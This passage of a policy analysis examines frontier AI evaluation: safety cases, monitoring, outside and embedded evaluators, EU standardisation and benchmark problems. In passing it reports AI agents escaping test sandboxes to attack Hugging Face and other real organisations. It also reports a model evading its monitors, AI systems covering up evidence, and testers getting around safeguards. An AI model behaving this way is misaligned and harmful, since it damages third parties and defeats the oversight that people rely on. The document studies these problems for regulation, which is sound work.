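Developers can reply that they base release decisions on more than test scores. They also have safeguards, monitor models after release, and can explain in a safety case why these measures together are acceptable. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It has published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and an example safety case for safeguards against misuse.

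A written argument is better than a list of scores because the developer has to state its assumptions, such as who will have access to the model and which tools the model can use, so a critic can dispute a particular step. The developer can also limit the claim to what the evidence supports. No test can show that a model is safe in general, but a developer may be able to show that one version, with certain safeguards and for certain users, fails less often than a stated rate.

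The easiest safety case to make is that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. METR's assessment of Sol was largely of this kind, because METR considers capabilities the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for now. OpenAI can no longer make this argument about Astra and cyberattacks. It has to argue that its safeguards will stop criminals from misusing the model, and that the model itself will rarely attempt anything harmful. The evidence for both claims is weaker than the evidence a good capability test would provide.

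Evaluators can at least measure how long skilled people need to defeat a model's safeguards. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still found some way to bypass every system they tested. A delay of several hours will discourage casual misuse, but it will stop a determined group only if the developer notices the attempts and blocks them in time.

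Monitoring is meant to provide that protection. Because it covers real use, it also helps when a model behaves differently in tests it recognises. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road. OpenAI now monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, including use by outside customers. But it found that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI remains confident in the release because its alignment tests show that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect restrictions.

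This part of OpenAI's argument is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's monitor in the Codex test identified misconduct by judging the model's written reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, serious ratings could have fallen from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra partly because the monitor missed more misconduct. The honeypot test doesn't have this weakness, because it recorded what the model did, but it covers only one narrow situation. A safety case should state which of its tests would still provide evidence of safety if the model's reasoning were uninformative.

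Developers can also overestimate the combined protection from several layers. A filter and a monitor that each miss one attack in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 only if their errors are independent. An attack that gets past the filter may be unusually well disguised, which would make it more likely to get past the monitor too. If the monitor misses one in ten of those attacks, the combined rate is one in 1,000. Testers can measure the combined rate by attacking both layers at once, and a regulator should ask for that figure instead of two separate ones.

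After release, monitoring can supply the millions of trials that no developer could run beforehand. Three million monitored uses without a failure would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million for that kind of use, if the monitor works and the uses are reasonably independent. Monitoring is a sensible way to learn about small, reversible failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, but not about whether a model will help somebody start an epidemic, because the first failure would already be a disaster. For such harms, the safety case has to show before release either that the model can't give the necessary help or that people who want it can't get it.

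## Who should run the tests, and under what conditions?

Developers write their own safety cases and run most of the tests that support them. A law could also require tests by an outside firm, a government institute or embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company for weeks or months.

| Who tests? | Expertise | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best, but may lack specialists in weapons or crime | Complete | None | Can test throughout training |
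| A paid outside firm | Specialists in particular risks | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who chooses and pays the firm | Often only days before release |
| A government institute | Can draw on classified knowledge | Whatever the developer agrees to, unless a law gives it more | No commercial ties, but the government may want its AI companies to succeed | Often only days before release |
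| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists who also learn how the company works | At best, close to that of staff | Usually there at the company's invitation | Slow, but with time to follow up what they find |

Some developers already use both government and non-government testers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes among its testers, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

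The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that outside testers can help confirm that a developer's internal tests effectively measure the relevant capabilities and risks. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) emphasises that outsiders can think of new ways to probe a model. Evaluators who only confirm the developer's work can do much of it from the developer's records, but those looking for something the developer missed need access to the model, plenty of time and the freedom to change the plan.

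### The Code's rule and its two exceptions

A provider that signs the EU's Code of Practice must have independent external evaluators test its model, in addition to running its own evaluations. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider. They must also know the risk in question well, have experience of testing models and keep information secure. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission, because it could otherwise learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

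The Code makes an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the provider has already assessed and found acceptable. The new model must not create materially different risk scenarios or score noticeably higher on lightweight benchmarks. The two models must also have no known differences that would foreseeably increase the risk.

This exception spares providers from commissioning outside tests for every small update, which is sensible while qualified testers are scarce. But the provider decides whether the exception applies, based largely on its own benchmarks, which are poor at revealing propensities. A new version could score the same as the old one and still be more inclined to attack systems outside its task. The provider would have to take that difference into account if it knew about it, but without a suitable test it may not know.

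The other exception covers a provider that can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The provider must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which should mean a wider safety margin. A provider could cause the shortage itself by offering terms that good evaluators refuse, such as a veto over their report, so the AI Office should ask what terms the provider offered as well as how long it searched.

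### Scoring the evaluators

Both the rule and the second exception depend on which evaluators count as qualified and independent. On 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented proposed requirements to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, the Office wants to develop at least parts of a system for scoring how qualified and independent evaluators are. Evaluators should be experts in the risk, be skilled at testing, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

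The participants gave positive feedback but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office responded at the workshop and in a written report, and says its views may change as the field develops. The scores would apply to evaluators whom providers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which invited experts to the July workshop, excluded the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

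METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no compensation for evaluating models, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can operate without developers' fees. However, it still can't evaluate an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

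Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is a harder case because a score based only on fees would ignore the influence of a possible takeover. OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, The Information had reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea. Individual evaluators may also have financial interests, such as shares in a developer. Apollo Research excludes staff with such an interest from the relevant evaluation.

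An evaluator can take a developer's fee without depending on it. A firm that earns 2% of its revenue from one developer can afford to lose that client, but one that earns 60% probably can't. The AI Office could score that share, together with any investments or takeover talks, when judging an evaluator's independence.

A legal duty that applies to every provider can't rely on unpaid evaluators for long. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay evaluators and argues that they need a viable business model. A law could require the developer to pay a regulator, which would then choose and pay the evaluator, so that the developer could not reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

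### What can a tester conclude with limited access?

The Code requires appropriate access for external evaluators but does not specify what this means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, AL1 to AL3, each combining a type of access to the model with an amount of information about it. It also discusses how much time evaluators need.

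At AL1, evaluators have "black-box" access, which means they can ask the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. They receive little information about how the developer built and tested it. They can still demonstrate a dangerous ability or a weakness in the safeguards, but if they find nothing, they can't say much about what better techniques would have revealed.

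AL2 adds substantial information about the model and "grey-box" access to some of its internal calculations, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Evaluators can then measure some abilities more precisely. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A black-box tester would have to ask the question about 320 times to estimate that chance to within five percentage points, while a grey-box tester can often read it directly. Knowing what the developer has already tested also helps evaluators look for gaps.

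At AL3, evaluators receive comprehensive information, have "white-box" access to all of the model's internal calculations, and can fine-tune the model. If a model fails a test but succeeds after a little fine-tuning, it may have been hiding the ability or refusing to use it. Failure even after serious attempts at fine-tuning is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability, though not proof.

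Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. Under the Code, that decision always depends partly on evaluations, so AL3 should be needed much more often than Charnock and colleagues suggest. AL1 also fits poorly with the Code's rule that testers must match the attackers in the risk scenario, because some attackers can fine-tune a model, which black-box testers can't do.

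More access helps little if evaluators have no time to use it. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of the Code's 20 business days. In a week, evaluators might find a bug in their harness but have no time to fix it and repeat a long agent test.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Evaluators could use the model's word probabilities to work out details of its design, or carry knowledge from one developer to a competitor. A malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, records of what evaluators do, and interfaces that show some of the model's internal calculations without handing over the parameters. Outsiders can also attack the evaluator. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen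 one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but the incidents support the Code's security requirement.

### Evaluators inside the company

Even AL3 may not be enough to judge a model's propensities because, as METR has argued, better training and better concealment can produce the same test results. For a similar reason, Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", in which outsiders would examine intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. For example, a developer might notice that a model lies, train it until the visible lying stops, and release a model that passes every honesty test. An evaluator who sees only the final version wouldn't know there was anything to investigate.

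Embedded evaluation is meant to give outsiders this kind of evidence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 defines it as giving qualified independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. The call cites a white paper by GovAI and a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum as examples of the approach. The letter sets out minimum conditions for embedding evaluators, including independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

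The AI Office will discuss the approach at a workshop in January 2027. It has asked what access suits each type of assessment, how evaluators could widen the scope after they have started, and on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report. It has also raised the possibility of rotating evaluators and requiring cooling-off periods, which could stop evaluators from becoming too close to the company. The call cites Apollo Research's principles for embedded evaluations as an example of what a proposal could cover. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "meta-transparency" as essential in Apollo's own work with OpenAI. This is the right of evaluators to explain publicly the conditions and limitations under which they worked.

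Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluation in September 2026, but the agreements they have since made differ considerably. The table compares three of them.

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public |
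| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

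Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR has the highest of three tiers of access at Anthropic. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in that tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. If a law required developers to embed evaluators but accepted any of these tiers, developers would have little reason to offer the highest.

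OpenAI's arrangements fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce does not have comparable access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that standards for embedded evaluation don't exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

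The approved list is a serious restriction, because evaluators looking for blind spots often don't know in advance whom to ask. Apollo's agreement, as quoted by thezvi, also bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours, but if an employee tells Apollo about a problem that left no written record, the public may never hear of it. Apollo is at least allowed to disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

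Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, promising evaluators access to staff achieves little if staff think they could lose their jobs for speaking candidly. A rule on embedded evaluation should therefore specify what employees may tell evaluators and protect those who share that information.

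The assessments are also limited in scope. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for successful actions). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI described this in a footnote as less expansive than METR's own proposal. Mother Jones belongs to an organisation that is suing OpenAI, but the footnote is public. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Regulators could assign that task to auditors, as Illinois has done.

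Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But bank inspectors work for a public authority and have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement after an unwelcome report, and the only penalty would be bad publicity.

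Outsiders have nevertheless found things with less than employee-like access. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had discovered a number of new vulnerabilities. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on evidence readers can't see, and other evaluators could easily do the same.

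### Who controls the report?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

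The dispute is hard to settle because the same detail can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, evaluators might conclude that a new training method makes a model's written reasoning misleading. If the developer removes the description of the method, readers can't judge whether the conclusion follows, but publishing it would let competitors copy the method.

Giving a regulator the complete report and the public a redacted one could reduce the problem. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is a useful check, but it is still part of the organisation under assessment. In the EU, the AI Office would be a better recipient. The public version should show where the developer removed something and whether this affects the conclusions. It should also list any access the evaluators requested but didn't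 get, as Transluce intends to do.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay with a fixed limit is reasonable for a weakness that criminals could exploit. There is much less reason to delay publishing a finding that a company skipped a test it had promised.

Evaluators may soften a report even when the developer cannot veto it. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits, and did not receive a more complete set of transcripts until the last visit. In response to OpenAI's comments, they made redactions and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said that, apart from the redactions,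 nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But Reuters reports that they also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced some of their judgements.

This admission is strong evidence that access by invitation limits evaluators' independence, because the evaluators had good reason to play the problem down. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A legal right of access would remove much of the pressure on evaluators, because a developer could no longer respond to criticism by inviting no evaluators next time.

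### When a test causes harm

Whoever runs a test must also run it safely. To test whether a model can hack into a network, evaluators often switch off its safeguards, give it tools and tell it to attack a target. In 2026, several models went on to attack real organisations.

The attack on Hugging Face came from AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet during a cyber evaluation. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's non-profit control, says the attack involved over 17,000 individual actions in one weekend and that Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

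On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. One of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported. AISI also had an incident on the live internet, which suggests that moving tests from companies to governments would not solve the problem.

The incidents also disrupted legitimate testing, because Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations while it improved its security. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state attorney general claims the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court has yet to assess this claim.

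The Code's definition of a rigorous evaluation does not cover whether the test is safe to run, so a standard for test environments should. It could start by requiring evaluators to isolate the environment from outside systems by default, and to try to break out of it themselves before they put a model in it. They should repeat the check whenever they change the configuration. These checks might have caught Anthropic's errors in April.

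The barriers should also match the ability the evaluators are testing. If they want to know whether a model can break into a well-defended network, they can't assume that an ordinary sandbox will contain it. If a test needs the live internet, the environment itself should block all but a short list of permitted destinations. Clear instructions help, but they did not completely stop GPT-6 Astra's attacks in AISI's simulation.

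Someone with the authority to stop the test must monitor it throughout, and the agents must not be able to alter the records. METR warns that AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommends protecting monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. If an agent escapes the test environment, the evaluator should have to tell the affected organisation and the regulator within a fixed time. The contract between developer and evaluator should specify who gives this notice and who pays for any damage.

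Stricter isolation can make a test less informative, because a model may suspect that its surroundings are simulated, as Astra often did in AISI's test. For most tests of propensities, weaker evidence is still better than risking harm to people who never agreed to take part.

Safety can also conflict with the evaluator's independence. The Code forbids providers from storing or analysing an external evaluator's inputs and the model's outputs without permission, but the provider may be the only party able to detect a model escaping from its servers. Evaluators could permit automated monitoring solely to detect escapes, provided the teams that train the model cannot see the records.

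## How does a test method become a standard?

A rule for isolating test environments could become a technical standard fairly soon, because engineers broadly know how to isolate a computer system and an inspector can check whether they did. A rule that a model must score below 50% on a particular set of biology questions would also be a standard, but experts would first have to agree on the questions, the test harness and the threshold. A legal requirement for "standardised" evaluations could therefore mean common terms and reports, a common procedure, or common test content with a pass mark.

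### What is ready to standardise?

Terms and reporting formats are closest to ready for standardisation. A format for uplift studies, for example, could require every provider to state who took part, what the comparison group could use, which harness the model had and how wide the confidence interval was. Providers running quite different studies could all use it, and it would not go out of date whenever models improved. The Code of Practice already lists what a report to the AI Office must contain, and ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard from 2022, defines basic AI vocabulary. But providers don't share a format for biological uplift studies, so GovAI has recommended a standard one, and NIST was still collecting views on the main testing terms in August 2026.

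A common procedure would cover how evaluators choose a sample size, draw out a model's abilities, grade answers and keep records, without prescribing the questions. Official guidance is most developed for question sets that are graded automatically, although uplift studies and propensity tests often matter more for assessing catastrophic risks.

Organisations can share part of a test procedure as software. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) calls for evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which the Code later required, as well as portability. A test is portable if other organisations can run it on their own machines without much extra engineering. The paper's examples include METR's Task Standard, a common format for agent tasks, and Inspect, AISI's software for running and scoring evaluations. With a shared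 format, evaluators are less likely to change the tools or the scoring rule by accident.

Specific tests with a pass mark are furthest from ready for the dangers Article 55 covers. Researchers would need a test whose score predicts harm, and the 2025 laboratory trial showed that biology quizzes predict it poorly. The test would also have to stay useful for longer than it takes to adopt a standard.

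### From a Commission request to a harmonised standard

In the EU, a technical standard gets its strongest legal effect by becoming a harmonised standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the process, which has four main steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standardisation organisations, naming the legal requirements that the standards should cover. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies.
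2. Their joint technical committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national bodies. Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft.
3. CEN and CENELEC publish each standard once their members have agreed on it.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the AI Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

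Only the last step creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider following the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case. An annex to the standard shows which clause corresponds to which legal requirement.

The Commission first requested AI standards in 2023 and replaced that request in 2025 with one covering ten areas, including data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. In 2024 the JRC, the Commission's research service, reported that work was slower than those involved had expected, because committees struggled to agree even on which standards to write. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems so that standards and other support could be put in place.

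The first reference appeared in late 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), more than three years after the first request. The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management systems, so a provider that follows it is presumed to meet Article 17. That presumption does not extend to the accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15. The draft standard on those subjects, prEN 18229-2, was still being written in January 2026, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026).

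All ten areas concern high-risk systems. The Commission does not appear to have requested any standard for general-purpose models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* gives August 2027 or later as the expected date for such standards. A later date seems much more likely, because if the Commission made a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first reference would appear around the middle of 2030.

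The Act has a fallback, but the Commission can't use it yet. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself, which create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It must first have requested a standard, and the standardisation organisations must have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. The Commission must also expect no suitable standard within a reasonable period. Requesting a standard on evaluating general-purpose models would therefore be useful even if the Commission expected the committees to fail, because their failure would allow it to write the specifications itself.

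The drafters of harmonised standards have considerable influence over what authorities must presume to be lawful, but outsiders can't easily follow their work. On 27 November 2026, EU Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

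### Does the Code of Practice create a presumption of conformity?

The text of the Act does not support the view, found in some commentary, that the Code has the same legal effect as a harmonised standard. For example, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, said that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity" and described this as a strong incentive to sign it.

Article 40 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*) grants a presumption of conformity to systems and general-purpose models that conform to harmonised standards referenced in the Official Journal. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, whereas compliance with a harmonised standard grants them a presumption of conformity. The drafters used different wording for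 the two in the same paragraph, so they presumably intended different effects.

Article 56(6), also on ai-act-law.eu, doesn't change this, because it mentions no presumption. It requires the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate. The Commission may then approve the code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" in the EU. The Office and the Board published favourable assessments of the Code in August 2025.

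There is some doubt about which of these steps makes a code "approved", a word that Article 55(2) also uses. The Commission's guidelines let providers rely on a code once the Office and the Board have found it adequate. This reading is sensible because the Act separates that assessment from the grant of general validity. CSET assumed that an implementing act would follow. The answer could matter to a company that hasn't signed, but the Code creates no presumption under either reading.

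| Instrument | Who writes it? | Effect for a provider that follows it | State for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity | Apparently not requested |
| Common specification | The Commission | Presumption of conformity | Unavailable until a request for a standard has failed |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, with the AI Office organising the work | Evidence of compliance, which the Commission assesses | In use since August 2025 |

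Suppose a provider follows the Code, but the AI Office thinks the provider's testers didn't try hard enough to elicit the model's biological knowledge. The Office can find the provider's evidence insufficient. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard on elicitation, the Office would have to prove that the provider had still breached the Act. While test methods are immature, the Code's weaker legal effect benefits the public, because a provider can't rely on a poor test as a legal defence merely because the Code allowed it.

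### International standards and a proposed taskforce

European committees prefer to build on international standards. Agreements such as the Vienna Agreement between CEN and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) allow them to refer to an international standard or adopt it in full. ISO publishes AI standards jointly with its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC.

ISO and IEC's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. The Commission found that its goals and definitions didn't match the quality management system required by the AI Act, so it requested the standard that became EN 18286. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must show separately that it meets Article 17 of the Act.

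Other international documents deal more directly with testing. ISO/IEC TS 4213 sets out ways to measure how well a program sorts things into classes, and ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 recommends that testers justify their choice of metrics by the risks involved. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, existing international standards in this area offer procedural guidance rather than detailed advice on acceptable performance. ISO and IEC have therefore left others to decide how well a system must perform.

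In a RAND working paper, Paskov and colleagues propose an EU taskforce of vetted independent researchers that could update standards for general-purpose models much faster. The taskforce would publish revised evaluation standards regularly, for example every twelve months or after a qualified alert. It would link each systemic risk to experiments that could demonstrate it, and state where a standard would not improve safety. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit the methods and results of evaluations, including those by the AI Office.

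The taskforce could be part of the AI Act's scientific panel, which already has the job of helping to develop evaluation methods and whose members must be independent of providers. It could also be a subgroup of the Act's advisory forum, which includes CEN and allows industry experts. The panel seems the better choice for a body that audits companies, and it could still ask industry for advice without admitting industry members.

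Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that the taskforce might struggle to match industry salaries, or might become slow and bureaucratic. Its standards could discourage new evaluators from entering the field, or create false confidence that the risks are under control. They suggest keeping other measures in reserve, such as shared testing infrastructure and rewards for people who find new risks.

The proposal also has a legal weakness, because only harmonised standards and common specifications create a presumption of conformity, and the taskforce could write neither. Its standards could still be good evidence of the "state of the art" that Article 55 requires, and a revised Code could refer to them. Providers would then have a strong reason to follow them, and the AI Office could still reject a test that no longer works.

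### China's pass rates

China has gone furthest in setting pass marks for tests of generative AI. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on the security of generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. The "T" in its name means it is recommended, not compulsory, but many public chatbots need a security assessment before launch, which gives companies a practical reason to follow it.

The standard developed from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. TC260-003 set the following minimum requirements.

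| What evaluators check | Size of the question bank | Questions drawn at random | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The two refusal tests complement each other, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the questions it should refuse but fail the test with questions it should answer. European and American evaluators could pair tests in the same way for safeguards against biological misuse, checking whether a filter that blocks weapons questions still lets doctors and students get help.

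TC260-003 prescribes the size and coverage of the question banks, but the provider supplies the questions. One company could write subtle questions and another obvious ones, and both could report 95%. An official could not tell from these scores which model was safer.

A model can also reach the overall pass mark while failing completely on one risk. The main bank must cover 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others. If a bank of 2,000 questions had only 20 on trade secrets, a model could get all of them wrong and lose about one percentage point. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but it would require many more questions, since 20 are far too few for a precise result.

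A 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. This may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate text, but not for instructions for making a weapon, because an attacker can keep asking until the model provides them. The risks covered by the Chinese test are mainly about the content of answers, such as breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A pass shows that a model usually gives acceptable answers to questions its provider chose. It is not evidence of whether the model can hack a network or evade human control.

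### How long does a test last?

Some tests become too easy for AI models much faster than committees can adopt them as standards. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

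The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and Epoch replaced it in June 2026 with a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to solve, a score of 5% would have meant solving about 9% of the sound ones (5/0.58). The correction therefore can't explain most of the increase.

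Making a test harder at the start only delays the problem. El Filali and Bedar cite Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, as advising that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. He considers a benchmark useless from the start if they already score 80% on it. Tier 4 met his criterion but lasted only 14 months. The first harmonised standard under the AI Act took about three times as long to produce, so a standard that named Tier 4 in its first draft could have been useless well before anyone adopted it.

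Saturation is a bigger problem for ranking models than for applying a single threshold. If a law requires extra safeguards above 50%, a score of 97.6% still shows that a model needs them. But if all the models above 50% score near the maximum, the regulator can't use the test to decide which of them need even stronger safeguards. A replacement should therefore be ready before the old test saturates.

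### Public tests leak, and secret ones are hard to check

A published test can end up in a model's training data, as OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks showed. Keeping the test secret reduces this risk but makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions or repeat the result. Standardisers therefore face a serious conflict, because a standard should be open to inspection but a test works best if developers haven't seen it.

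The conflict is less severe if reproducibility only requires that some independent group can repeat the test. The AI Office could hold the questions and have two qualified laboratories run them separately. It could publish the procedure, how closely the laboratories' results agreed, and a few harmless sample questions. For ordinary subjects, it could also publish old questions after replacing them, as examination boards do, so that outsiders can look for faults. Detailed questions about weapons or cyberattacks would have to stay secret.

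A regulator could also write one set of questions, split it randomly in half and publish only one half. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in the public half but only 80% in the secret half. If each half has several hundred questions, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer has probably trained the model on the public questions or very similar ones, and the 80% is the better guide to how the model will treat new requests.

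Developers who know a test's subject and format can train towards it without seeing the questions, by writing thousands of similar examples. This raises the score on an ordinary benchmark. Developers want a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge, so they could train the model to refuse or fail that type of question, leaving much of the knowledge accessible through other wording. Fine-tuning the model to remove refusals, as the Code may require, is a partial defence.

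A model that should fail can pass even a secret test if its developer submits it often enough. In the earlier example, a model that really solves 55% of a type of question has an 8% chance of passing a 200-question test by scoring below the 50% limit. If its developer could submit 20 practically identical versions, with new questions each time, at least one would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.92²⁰). A standard should therefore limit the number of attempts and require developers to report all of them.

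### A pass mark is a value judgement

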